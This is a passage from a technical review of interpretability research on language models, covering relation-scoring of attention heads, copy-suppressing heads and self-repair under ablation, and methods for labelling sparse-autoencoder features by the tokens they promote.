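The list has 20 relations of four types: algorithmic (a word to its first letter), factual (a country to its capital), linguistic (an adjective to its comparative) and translation. For most relations, k was 10 in GPT-2 xl, Phi-2 and two Pythia models, and 25 in two Llama-3.1 models, which have larger vocabularies. A head counts as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15%. Applying the same score to the reversed table finds heads that suppress the target token.

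Random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real ones almost never reached the 15 per cent threshold. In GPT-2 xl, 5 random matrices passed for at least one relation, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads. In the other five models, no random matrix passed. The threshold therefore separates trained heads from noise, although a head that passes may still fail on most pairs.

One of the relations, from a year to the following year, is a form of succession. Between 14 and 47 heads passed for it in each of the four models tested, and the best head in Pythia 12B had the next year in its top ten for essentially every pair. The studies above found only two or three successor heads, partly because the successor score requires the correct token to come first, while this test only requires it to be in the top ten. A head that responds to "1728" by promoting all the years around it would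 pass.

### Testing the relation scores

Elhelo and Geva checked the scores against the heads' outputs when the model runs. They used short prompts such as "This is a document about England" and looked for "London" among the top tokens of each head's output. In Llama-3.1 8B, the two scores correlated at 0.71 to 0.95 for most relations when each head could attend only to the word in question. With normal attention, many correlations stayed about the same, but some fell, such as the one for mapping a word to its last letter, which dropped from 0.67 to 0.36. The drops were sometimes larger in the Pythia models and GPT-2 xl. For most relations, correlations were similar for single-token words and words that split into several tokens.

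They then removed the highest-scoring heads and tested the model on tasks that need the relation.

| Model and relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 75 | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Pythia 12B, year to following year | 56 | 92% | 0% | 87% |
| Pythia 12B, adjective to comparative | 150 | 91% | 20% | 82% |
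| Llama-3.1 8B, English to Spanish | 54 | 94% | 97% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1 70B, noun to pronoun | 154 | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the scores identify heads the model needs, especially since control-task accuracy barely changed or fell by only a few points. The comparative heads are less specific, because removing them also lowered control-task accuracy from 92% to 63%. In the last two rows, the model did just as well without the heads, so it must have another way to perform the task, even though the heads' high relation scores show that they can perform the mapping.

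The experiment also doesn't validate the 15% threshold. In Pythia 12B, 22 heads passed it for the "following year" relation, but the ablation removed 56 because it included heads with lower scores. Removing just the 22 would be a better test of the groups that MAPS reports.

Those groups overlap considerably. Of the heads with at least one relation, 38% in GPT-2 xl had relations of more than one type, compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. MAPS recovered all the heads that earlier studies of GPT-2 small and medium had identified as moving names or producing capitals, and it found further functions for each. In GPT-2 small, it missed two of the "backup" heads that take over when the main name-moving heads are disabled.

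### When the relation is not on the list

A head with low scores on all 20 relations may still have a clear function that nobody listed. For such heads, MAPS looks for the inputs on which the head acts most strongly. It measures how much W_OV lengthens or shortens each token's vector e_t:

saliency = ‖W_OV e_t‖ / ‖e_t‖

The method takes the 30 tokens with the highest ratio, finds the five tokens that the head promotes most for each, and asks GPT-4o to describe any pattern in the pairs or say there is none. Elhelo and Geva ran this on all 2,224 heads of GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, and GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of them. One head mapped periods of time to longer ones ("day" to "month", "month" to "year" and "year" to "decade"). This resembles succession, but a test set of weekdays and month names would not have revealed the pattern.

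In a human check, GPT-4o's judgement of whether a pattern was present was correct 80% of the time. Even an accurate description covers only 30 input tokens out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, and the saliency formula affects which 30. The formula measures the length of the head's output in the residual stream, without applying the unembedding. A head could score highly on tokens for which it writes mostly in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero, as entropy neurons do. The five "promoted" tokens would then reflect only the small remaining part of the output. Replacing the numerator with ‖W_U W_OV e_t‖ would avoid this, but it would miss heads that write information for later layers to use.

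A table of token pairs can't capture some functions. Elhelo and Geva name idioms and operations on position as likely gaps. Coverage is also lower in early layers, where heads may not yet work in terms of output tokens. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token can be essential to the model even if its table shows no recognisable relation.

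## Attention heads that suppress what other components predict

Some attention heads lower the logit of whatever token they attend to, and they attend mainly to tokens that earlier components predict. A table of such a head's inputs and outputs is easy to read, since almost every token suppresses itself. But the table doesn't show which token the head will suppress in a given text, because that depends on what the rest of the model has predicted so far.

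### Heads for and against the correct name

Researchers first studied these heads closely in a task where they seemed to do only harm. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave GPT-2 small prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, because John is the one giving. They measured performance by the logit difference:

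logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the correct name. The model gave the correct name the higher probability in 99.3% of the sentences.

Wang and colleagues scored each head by path patching its direct path to the logits, replacing its output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 raised the difference most (L9H6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0), and the researchers called them name movers. L10H7 and L11H10 lowered the difference substantially, and the researchers called them negative name movers.

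Wang and colleagues also computed what each head would write if it attended only to a single name. For the name movers, that name was among the five most promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the negative heads' output, the figure was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. This suggests that "suppresses names" is an accurate label for L10H7. They speculated that the negative heads help the model hedge, which lowers its loss when it is wrong.

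### Copy suppression in head L10H7

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied L10H7 on ordinary web text and arrived at a different label. They describe its main function in three steps, using the prompt "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, here "love".
2. L10H7 attends to the earlier occurrence of "love".
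3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for other tokens, including the correct "war".

They sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head was most helpful, which account for half of its total reduction in loss. In 80% of the sample, all three steps were present: a token from the context was among the ten most likely according to the logit lens, the two the head attended to most, and the ten it suppressed most. For example, in a text about Adobe users who "picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the model was initially likely to repeat "Adobe", and suppressing it raised the probability of the correct token, "passwords".

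The weights support the second and third steps. For the third, McDougall and colleagues computed the head's table of input and output tokens with the first MLP applied to the embeddings, as in the work on successor heads. For 84.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten tokens that the head suppressed most. In real text, this held in 78.2% of cases where the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention. Many of the tokens that the head did not suppress this strongly were function words, and "of", "that" and "the" were among the least suppressed.

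For the second step, they calculated how strongly the head would attend to token j if the model were predicting token i:

score(i, j) = u_i^T W_QK MLP_0(e_j)

Here u_i is the unembedding row of the predicted token, e_j is the embedding of the context token, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. For 95.7% of predicted tokens, the highest-scoring context token was the same token.

This result alone could be misleading. GPT-2 uses the same embedding matrix for input and output, so a head that only attends to earlier copies of the current input token might produce a similar pattern. To test this, McDougall and colleagues put the input representation on both sides of the formula, and the matching was much weaker. The head therefore seems to attend specifically to tokens that the model is predicting.

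In 42% of cases, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a related form, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". A label that names a single token is therefore slightly too narrow, because the head suppresses a word and its variants.

### How much of the head this mechanism explains

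The researchers then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept the head's output only from the 5% of context tokens that the logit lens rated most likely to come next. They kept only the part of each output along the token's own unembedding row, and only if it lowered that token's logit. They replaced the output from all other tokens with its average.

To score the result, they compared the model's predictions with the original ones, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence D:

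share explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(whole direct effect removed)

Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's direct effect on predictions, and 88.1% for the 1% of predictions that the head affected most. To illustrate the calculation, if removing the head's direct effect changes the predictions by 0.0100, and keeping only copy suppression still leaves a change of 0.0023, then copy suppression explains 77% of the effect.

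This test is unusually thorough because it covers general text rather than one task. It does distinguish L10H7, which scored highest at 76.9%. But restrictions of this kind also preserved more than 50% of the effect for many other heads in the last three layers, so zero is the wrong baseline and the 76.9% is less decisive.

Copy suppression's share of the head's effect also depends on the measure. It accounts for 82% of the head's average reduction in loss, but only 45% when increases in loss are not allowed to cancel decreases. The head worsens predictions almost as often as it improves them. McDougall and colleagues found this is normal for heads in the last three layers, most of which have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions.

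McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is good at describing what the head does to a token once it attends to it, but less good at predicting how strongly it will attend. Their main test used the head's actual attention weights for the tokens it kept. In a further experiment, they recomputed attention from the predicted tokens' unembedding directions alone and recovered only 25% of the effect. Including related word forms and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%.

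### Why "suppresses names" is the wrong label

In the task with Mary and John, L10H7 lowers "Mary" because the name movers have just promoted "Mary". When Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers, L10H7's contribution to the logit difference went from negative to positive, although both names were still in the sentence. L10H7 also suppresses tokens that aren't names. On repeated sequences of random tokens, induction heads promote whatever came next the first time, and L10H7 suppressed that prediction more than any other head.

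Unlike the suppression neurons described earlier, whose weights fix which tokens they suppress, L10H7 can suppress almost any token in the vocabulary, and the earlier layers determine which one.

The head can improve predictions on average, although the label also suggests that it makes them worse. Suppose that before the head acts, the model gives "love" a probability of 60% and "war" 20%, and the head lowers the logit of "love" by 2. The probability of "love" falls to 17% and that of "war" rises to 42%. The loss falls by 0.73 if "war" is correct and rises by 1.27 if "love" is correct. The head reduces the average loss if "love" is correct less than about 37% of the time in such contexts. The sentences about Mary and John contain only cases where copying the promoted name is correct, so the head could only look harmful there.

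McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 increases the entropy of the model's predictions and reduces its overconfidence, whereas most other heads do the opposite. They warn that this may be a side effect, and that the head may have formed during training to correct naive copying by earlier heads. A third theory is that the head counteracts a tendency to repeat the current token, which arises because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. This can't be the full explanation, because they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

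More recent work somewhat supports the copying theory. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters through training on a similar name task, and found that suppression developed later than copying. This order is expected if suppression corrects copying, but it doesn't prove that it does.

The suppressing heads in these models also help with the task by attending to the repeated name, "John" in our example, and lowering its logit. In the smallest model, the head that helped most in this way gave the second "John" 93% of its attention. A suppressing head can lower or raise the same logit difference, depending on which name it attends to.

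Two heads can even have the same output pattern but different mechanisms. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found a copy-suppressing head in small models trained to sort lists. This head runs in parallel with the copying head, so it can't respond to that head's output the way L10H7 responds to the name movers. It still improves the copying head's calibration. A head that suppresses the tokens it attends to is therefore not necessarily reacting to an earlier prediction.

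### Removing a head and measuring too little

Copy suppression complicates ablation experiments. If a researcher removes a head that promotes "Mary", later heads that were suppressing "Mary" suppress it less, which restores part of the lost logit. Researchers call this self-repair, although it doesn't require any component designed for repair.

In an invented example, a head directly adds 3 to the correct token's logit, which is 6. Without self-repair, removing the head would lower the logit to 3, but with self-repair it falls only to 5.

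| Contribution to the correct logit | Before removal | After removal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The removed head | 3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| A copy-suppressing head | −1.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| A backup head | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| Everything else | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Change in the normalisation scale | 0 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Total | 6.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 |

Self-repair is the change in the logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect, which here is −1 − (−3) = 2. Ablation gives the head's effect as 1 because it measures the drop in the logit after the rest of the model has compensated, while direct logit attribution gives 3 because it measures only the head's direct contribution.

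In an extreme case of this, removing all three name movers in the name task lowered the logit difference by only 5%. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the repair to the two negative heads, which suppressed the correct name less once the name movers were gone. Much of the rest came from eight backup heads, which contribute little in the intact model and begin to promote the correct name after the removal. Backup heads promote the tokens they attend to and attend less to a name that the name movers are already copying, whereas negative heads suppress the tokens they attend to and attend more to such a name.

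McDougall and colleagues tested whether the backup heads read the "Mary" direction in the residual stream to detect that "Mary" has already been promoted. They removed that direction from the name movers' output before it reached the later heads, which made little difference to most backup heads. The signal that holds them back must therefore lie mostly in other parts of the name movers' output, which the label "promotes Mary" does not describe. Even the negative heads responded partly to those other parts.

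Backup heads are also hard to find by removing one head at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 heads of GPT-2 small other than the name movers by the effect of removing each one. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the paper instead ranked heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed, the figure was 94%.

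The balance between these mechanisms varies with the model and the amount of damage. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed heads that retrieve answers from the context and divided the repair into weaker copy suppression, the response of all other components, and normalisation. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, the other components supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. With 20 or more removed, the other components supplied at least twice as much as the weakening of copy suppression. Some repair also appeared in a Pythia model when the researchers kept the heads but stored their weights at low precision, so repair doesn't require complete removal.

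"Backup" and "repair" may be misleading words for some of this behavior. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent repair often reveals opposition that was present before the ablation, and it calls the opposing components counterweights. On the name task, all seven heads that fitted its model of this relationship were counterweights. This interpretation suits copy-suppressing heads well, since they are already active in the intact model. It seems less natural for heads that contribute almost nothing until the name movers are removed.

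Training can also change the amount of self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that further training on the name task increased the self-repair that follows the removal of L9H9. The paper presents this as an initial investigation and doesn't establish the cause.

### Self-repair in ordinary text

The name task might be a special case, so Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair on general text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, using one million tokens for most models. They removed one head at a time by replacing its output with its output on unrelated text, and focused on the 2% of tokens where that head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in several model families. The repair was usually incomplete, so removing a head still did some damage on average.

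Surprisingly, repair occurred even when the removed heads were in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later head or MLP could respond. The final normalisation causes this repair. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual vector usually shortens that vector, so the normalisation scales up the other components' contributions to the logits. An analysis that freezes the normalisation scale misses this effect.

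Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 1, and the scale before the head is removed is 1.05 times the scale afterwards. Removing the head leaves 9, which becomes 9.45 when divided by the smaller scale, so the logit falls by 0.55 instead of 1. Nearly half of the effect seems to have been repaired, although no other component has changed its output. A direct effect computed with the recalculated scale would not count this as repair.

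Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair. In the example with a direct effect of 3 and a repair of 2, normalisation would compensate for 0.9 logits on the first reading and 0.6 on the second. Their description of the measurement supports the first reading.

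They also say that the estimate is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is. Dividing by small direct effects produces extreme values, so they raised negative shares to zero and lowered shares above 100% to 100% before averaging. This capping can inflate the average. If the share is −50% on one token and +50% on another, the true mean is zero, but the capped mean is 25%. The evidence that the scale usually shrinks is stronger. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, it shrank on 90.7% of the selected tokens.

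Some neurons in the last MLP also partly cancel a head's effect, and they cancel less of it when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, the neuron that responded most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Which neurons do this varies from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest that these neurons may include the suppression neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found, which would explain why different neurons respond to different predicted tokens.

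The main caution is that the amount of self-repair for a single head varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the original direct effect, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had a substantial direct effect on many tokens, but the size of that effect was almost useless for predicting how much the logit would change when the head was removed. A rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired" would therefore be wrong in most individual cases. Replacing a head's output also puts the model in a state that it may never reach on real text, and some self-repair may be a by-product of that.

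### Choosing components for a circuit

Self-repair and suppression both make it risky to treat the highest-scoring components as the circuit for a task, as researchers often do. Removing components one at a time underestimates the importance of those that have backups, and direct logit attribution doesn't count effects that pass through later layers. In the name task, four heads in layers 7 and 8 affect the logits mainly by steering the name movers away from "John". Someone who added heads in order of direct effect until the circuit worked might have to include many unnecessary ones before reaching these four.

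van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, report over-large circuits of this kind in a transformer that turns numerical data into mathematical formulas. They replaced all components with average outputs, then restored them in order of importance to see when the model could again produce the sine function. Restoring the first 50 components brought no improvement, and the model needed nearly all of them to do well. A search that tested whole sets of components by patching found a working circuit of 57 components, with no redundant ones.

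The paper calls the unsuccessful method direct logit attribution, but the method scores each component by patching it out and measuring the change in the logit, which includes indirect effects. The components were also in the model's encoder, which has no direct path to the output logits. The experiment is good evidence against choosing a circuit from individual scores, but it doesn't test the readout through the unembedding matrix. Someone would need to repeat it on a language model to measure how much larger circuits based on that readout are.

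Suppressing heads cause a further problem for any method that explains a single logit. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) trace one token's logit backwards through the model to score each component's direct and indirect effects. They say their method structurally misses suppressive mechanisms, such as the negative name movers, because it works with logits instead of probabilities. On the name task in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping only the highest-scoring components, a tiny fraction of the total, raised the probability of the correct name to more than 140% of its original value. The probability fell again as they restored components that oppose the name.

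A method that explains a single token's logit cannot detect heads that act by lowering a competing token's logit. Negative name movers are a less clear example of this limitation because they lower the logit of "Mary" itself. The method can therefore give them a negative score, and they disappear only if the researcher keeps just the highest scores. In the "love" and "war" example, the suppressing head doubles the probability of "war" without changing its logit, so its score for "war" is zero. Its effect on the logit difference between "war" and "love" is +2, so the choice of comparison token matters as much as the choice of attribution method.

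## Sorting sparse-autoencoder features by their output tokens

Sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features are simpler to label than attention heads because each one always writes in the same direction, usually with the same sign. But each feature has one vector that determines when it is active and another that determines what it adds to the residual stream, and the two can be associated with different tokens.

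### What a feature reads and what it writes

If x is the model's activation vector at some layer, an SAE computes a feature's activation as

f = s(e · x + b)

Here e is the feature's encoder vector, b is a bias, and s is a function that sets most activations to zero. The direction d in which the feature writes is its decoder vector. Multiplying each vector by one of the model's token matrices gives two sets of scores:

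input scores = W_E e

output scores = W_U · Norm(d)

W_E is the embedding matrix, with one row per token. A token with a high input score tends to activate the feature, provided its embedding is still present in the residual stream. The feature directly promotes tokens with high output scores. These output scores are the same static readout used for neurons, with d in place of w_out and the final normalisation applied to d alone.

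*Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) was the first attempt to sort SAE features by the shape of their token effects. Bloom and Lin took the skew and kurtosis statistics that Gurnee and colleagues had used for neurons, applied them to features from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and found similar types. Prediction features promote sets such as digits or verbs of a particular form. Partition features separate tokens by whether they begin with a space or a capital letter. Suppression features looked like more skewed partition features, with no clear boundary between the two. Features with very high kurtosis often promoted closing brackets or quotation marks. Bloom and Lin set no exact thresholds and didn't count the features of each type.

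They also borrowed a method from genetics to test whether a feature promotes a given set of tokens. The method goes down the feature's ranking of the whole vocabulary and keeps a running sum, which rises at each token in the set and falls at each token outside it. Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens, three of them in the set, and the steps are +1/3 and −1/7 so that the sum ends at zero. The sum peaks at 0.86 if the three tokens rank first, second and fourth, but at only 0.24 if they rank second, fifth and ninth.

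This test can correct a label based on a feature's top tokens. The top tokens of feature 89 were pairs of capital letters after a space, but the feature promoted many kinds of tokens in capitals. The test can also lead to a label that is too narrow. Feature 2896 scored highly for common boys' names, but it also promoted titles such as "Mr", suppressed words related to women, and was often active on punctuation after "he" or "his". The test could not produce a better label than "boys' names" because it only checks sets that someone has listed in advance.

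### Output tokens in automatic descriptions

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features per layer, so researchers usually ask a language model to describe them. Most pipelines give the model the texts on which a feature is most active. EleutherAI, a research organisation, also used the tokens a feature promotes to sharpen these descriptions. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) later compared the two kinds of evidence systematically.

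They tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. For the output test, they fixed the feature's activation at unusually high or low values while the model generated text, and did the same with two random features. A language model then picked which of the three sets of text matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

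Descriptions based on activating texts generally did better on the input test, while those based on output tokens did better on the output test. For residual-stream features in Gemma-2-2B, descriptions from activating texts passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for descriptions from the static output scores. Combining the methods improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points on both tests in the Gemma model.

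Output tokens have a modest advantage that depends on where the features come from. For features trained on MLP outputs in the same model, descriptions from the static scores passed the output test only 37.2% of the time, barely above guessing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that individual MLP layers change the residual stream gradually, which would make features from those layers harder to steer with.

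In a manual comparison of the two descriptions for each of 100 Gemma features, the descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the output tokens expressed a more general concept, and in another 23%, the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. In the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation. The comparison covered only descriptions that had passed both tests, so agreement among ordinary features is probably lower.

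The blog post *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* describes a late-layer feature that is most active on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and whose output tokens include "day", "week" and "year". The feature seems to promote words for time after words for events, as in "election year". Grouping by output tokens would put it with other features that promote time words, some of which might be active after numbers or in weather reports.

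### Three criteria for a coherent token list

These studies leave open how many features have a clear token label. Liu and Deng, in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, try to answer this from the weights alone, using publicly available SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They chose three only moderately correlated statistics from 23 candidates and call a feature "semantic" if it passes all three.

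The first criterion is spelling similarity. For two tokens, the Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The similarity is

1 − distance / length of the longer token

"http" and "https" differ by one insertion, so their similarity is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The feature's score is the average similarity over all pairs of its top ten tokens.

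Liu and Deng measure embedding similarity as the average cosine between the embeddings of the same ten tokens. This measure can detect that "cold" and "ice" are related even though they share few letters.

The third criterion, top-100 entropy, measures whether a few tokens stand out from the rest. The softmax function turns the 100 highest output scores into weights p_i that sum to one, and the entropy is

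H = −Σ p_i log p_i

The entropy H is 0 if one token has all the weight and about 4.61 if all 100 tokens have equal weight. A feature needs high similarity on the first two criteria and low entropy.

None of the three statistics has a natural gap between coherent and incoherent features. Liu and Deng therefore chose a layer two thirds of the way through each model, used the median feature's value there as the cutoff for each criterion, and applied the same cutoffs to all other layers.

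| Model | Calibration layer | Spelling similarity above | Embedding similarity above | Entropy below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16 | 0.157 | 0.292 | 0.612 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27 | 0.195 | 0.332 | 0.550 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 0.154 | 0.092 | 2.911 |

### What the criteria favour

The entropy cutoffs differ greatly in strictness. When n tokens share the weight equally, the entropy is log n, so the Gemma cutoffs correspond to fewer than two tokens and the Llama cutoff to about 18. A feature that promotes the names of the seven days of the week equally, far above all other tokens, has an entropy of 1.95, so it would pass this criterion in Llama but fail it in both Gemma models.

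The spelling criterion favours variants of one word over words that share a topic. For example, the colours "red", "blue", "green", "yellow" and "black" have an average spelling similarity of 0.15, just below the cutoff in all three models. A feature that promoted only such words would fail the criterion, although a reader could easily see what they have in common. A word and its translation into another script have a similarity of zero.

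Topical sets can still pass if some of their words share letters. One feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled", "cold" and "frozen", and its several forms of "freeze" and "refrigerate" raise its spelling score to 0.315. However, most of the eight passing features that Liu and Deng show from this layer promote mainly forms of a single word, such as "trust", "your" or "perfect". Many of the prediction features that Bloom and Lin describe would probably fail. For example, verbs ending in "-ing" have only three letters in common and mostly differ in meaning, and their number alone would tend to raise the entropy.

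### Pass rates and tied embeddings

An average of 24.01% of features per layer passed the output-token test in Gemma-2-2B, and 25.62% passed in Gemma-2-9B. In both models, the pass rate was high in the first layers, fell towards the middle and rose again at the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, it started near zero and climbed to over 50% in the last layer.

Liu and Deng also applied the three criteria to the input scores, using cutoffs from an early layer. In Gemma, the pass rate again formed a U-shape across layers, with averages close to those for output tokens. In Llama, it was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model.

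The most likely explanation for the difference is that Gemma-2, like GPT-2, has tied embeddings, so W_U and W_E are the same matrix. If the encoder and decoder vectors of an early feature both point along the embedding of "cat", "cat" is at the top of both its lists, even if the feature only records which word the model has just read. Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices, so the decoder vector of such a feature need not resemble the unembedding row of any related token.

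The two vectors of a Gemma feature are similar, with an average cosine of about 0.8 (about 0.55 in early layers), while those of Llama features are much less alike. The features in the early half of Gemma's U-shape therefore probably mostly recognise input tokens. Labelling them "promotes cat" would confuse what they detect with what they predict, a risk that Bloom and Lin also note for GPT-2. One of their features promotes girls' names and is active on "ole" when it completes "Carole", so its output list may partly describe the name the model has just read.

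Some features in Gemma-2-2B are "dead", meaning they are not active on any text in a reference dataset. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate them with prompts built from the features' output tokens and descriptions. They succeeded for 62% of residual-stream features and 9.1% of MLP features, in most cases with only a start marker and a single token. Tying could also explain this result if a residual-stream feature's output tokens are often its input tokens as well. But each feature had about 1,600 chances to activate, so some of the successes may have been luck.

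The comparison between Gemma and Llama doesn't isolate tied embeddings as the cause, because the models also differ in training data and architecture, and different teams trained their SAEs. A cleaner test would compare two versions of one model that differ only in whether the embeddings are tied. Still, the Llama result is a good reason to keep both projections. Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose the output projection after trials on small samples of features drawn from all layers, so they could easily have missed an advantage of the input projection in the earliest layers.

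### How much depends on the cutoffs

It would be wrong to conclude that a quarter of Gemma's features have a meaning. Half the features in the calibration layer pass each criterion by construction. The share that passes all three there could be anything up to 50%, and would be 12.5% if the criteria were independent. Liu and Deng tested other percentiles of the calibration layer as cutoffs, making all three criteria looser or stricter together. These are the resulting average pass rates on output tokens:

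| Percentile used as cutoff | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (loose) | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
| 40 | 32.3% | 33.7% | 25.8% |
| 50 (main results) | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| 60 | 17.9% | 18.9% | 15.4% |
| 75 (strict) | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

The pass rate falls roughly fivefold from the loosest to the strictest setting, but the pattern across layers hardly changes. At every setting, the layers' pass rates had a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with those in the main results. The U-shape in Gemma and the rise in Llama are therefore much more reliable than any single percentage. The pattern across layers was less stable for input tokens, with correlations as low as 0.72 in Gemma-2-2B.

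The entropy criterion is also hard to interpret for input tokens. Its cutoffs for them lie between 4.597 and 4.605, and the maximum is 4.605, so a feature can pass with an almost perfectly even distribution over its top 100 tokens. Entropy depends on the size of the scores as well as their pattern, and Liu and Deng normalise the decoder vectors but not the encoder vectors. This probably explains why the cutoffs differ between input and output tokens.

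The paper gives no pass rates for random directions, so we can't tell how many features would pass by chance.

### Agreement with a language-model judge

To check the labels, Liu and Deng gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct the top five tokens of each feature and asked whether they expressed one coherent meaning. They tested 1,000 passing and 1,000 failing features from each of eight layers, for each model and projection. Cohen's kappa between Llama's answers and the criteria averaged 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With equal numbers of passing and failing features, this means that Llama's answers matched the criteria about 91% of the time.

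Features counted as failing this test only if they failed all three criteria. Liu and Deng left out features that passed one or two, which are the hardest to classify, so agreement across all features would probably be lower.

Liu and Deng told the judge to accept topical families, such as planets, and the same word in several languages, which the criteria can miss. On output tokens in Gemma-2-9B, the judge called about 14% of the features that failed the criteria coherent and rejected about 5% of those that passed. Passing is therefore good evidence that a list is readable, but failing is weaker evidence that it isn't. Since the judge saw only the lists, its answers don't show whether the features affect those tokens when the model runs.

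### Removing the features

Liu and Deng removed passing features from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much the logit of each feature's top token changed. They sampled 100 features from each of eight layers per model. For each feature, they took the text that activated it most, according to the online feature catalogue Neuronpedia, and cut the text off at the point of highest activation. They removed the feature at that point by subtracting f · d from the residual stream, then ran the later layers on the result.

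The baseline for a passing feature was another feature from the same layer that failed all three criteria, was active at the same position, and had a decoder vector within 5% of the passing feature's in length. Some passing features had no suitable baseline, and in layer 30 of Llama only 51 had one. The table gives the median absolute change in the logit of the passing feature's top token.

| Model and layer | Passing feature removed | Baseline removed | Pairs where the passing feature had the larger effect |
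|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

Across all 16 layers, the passing feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. The output projection therefore identifies a token that responds strongly to the feature, at least in one context. This matters because later layers could have cancelled the direct effect, especially for features in early layers.

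The size of the contrast is less informative. The researchers removed f · d but matched the baseline on the length of d, which doesn't account for the activation f. Each passing feature was at its peak on a text chosen for it, while the baseline happened to be active there. If their activations were 50 and 5, removing the passing feature would change the residual stream ten times as much. A baseline with a similar product of activation and decoder length would have been fairer.

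The measured token also comes from the passing feature's list. There is no reason to expect that removing a feature with a different list would affect that token, so the test doesn't show that features with coherent lists influence their own top tokens more than other features do. Liu and Deng also measured the change in the whole prediction, which avoids this problem. That change was also far larger for the passing features, but the difference in activation could partly explain this. Finally, absolute changes don't show whether the logit fell, as it should if the label "promotes this token" is correct, or rose.

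Measuring a feature's effect on the text that activates it most also limits the conclusion, because such text may be rare and the feature's ordinary activations may be much weaker. An effect of 7 logits at the peak doesn't establish how often the feature matters in typical text, or whether it affects the same token there. Researchers have to remove the feature across many contexts to find out.

### Features that steer the next layer's attention

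Most features fail the criteria for a coherent token list, but they may still do something useful. Liu and Deng looked for features that affect where the heads of the next layer attend. A head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from that position and earlier ones. If W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices, a feature i contributes W_Q Norm(d_i) to the query and a feature j contributes W_K Norm(d_j) to the key. The score between them is

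score(i, j) = (W_Q Norm(d_i)) · (W_K Norm(d_j)) / √(d_head)

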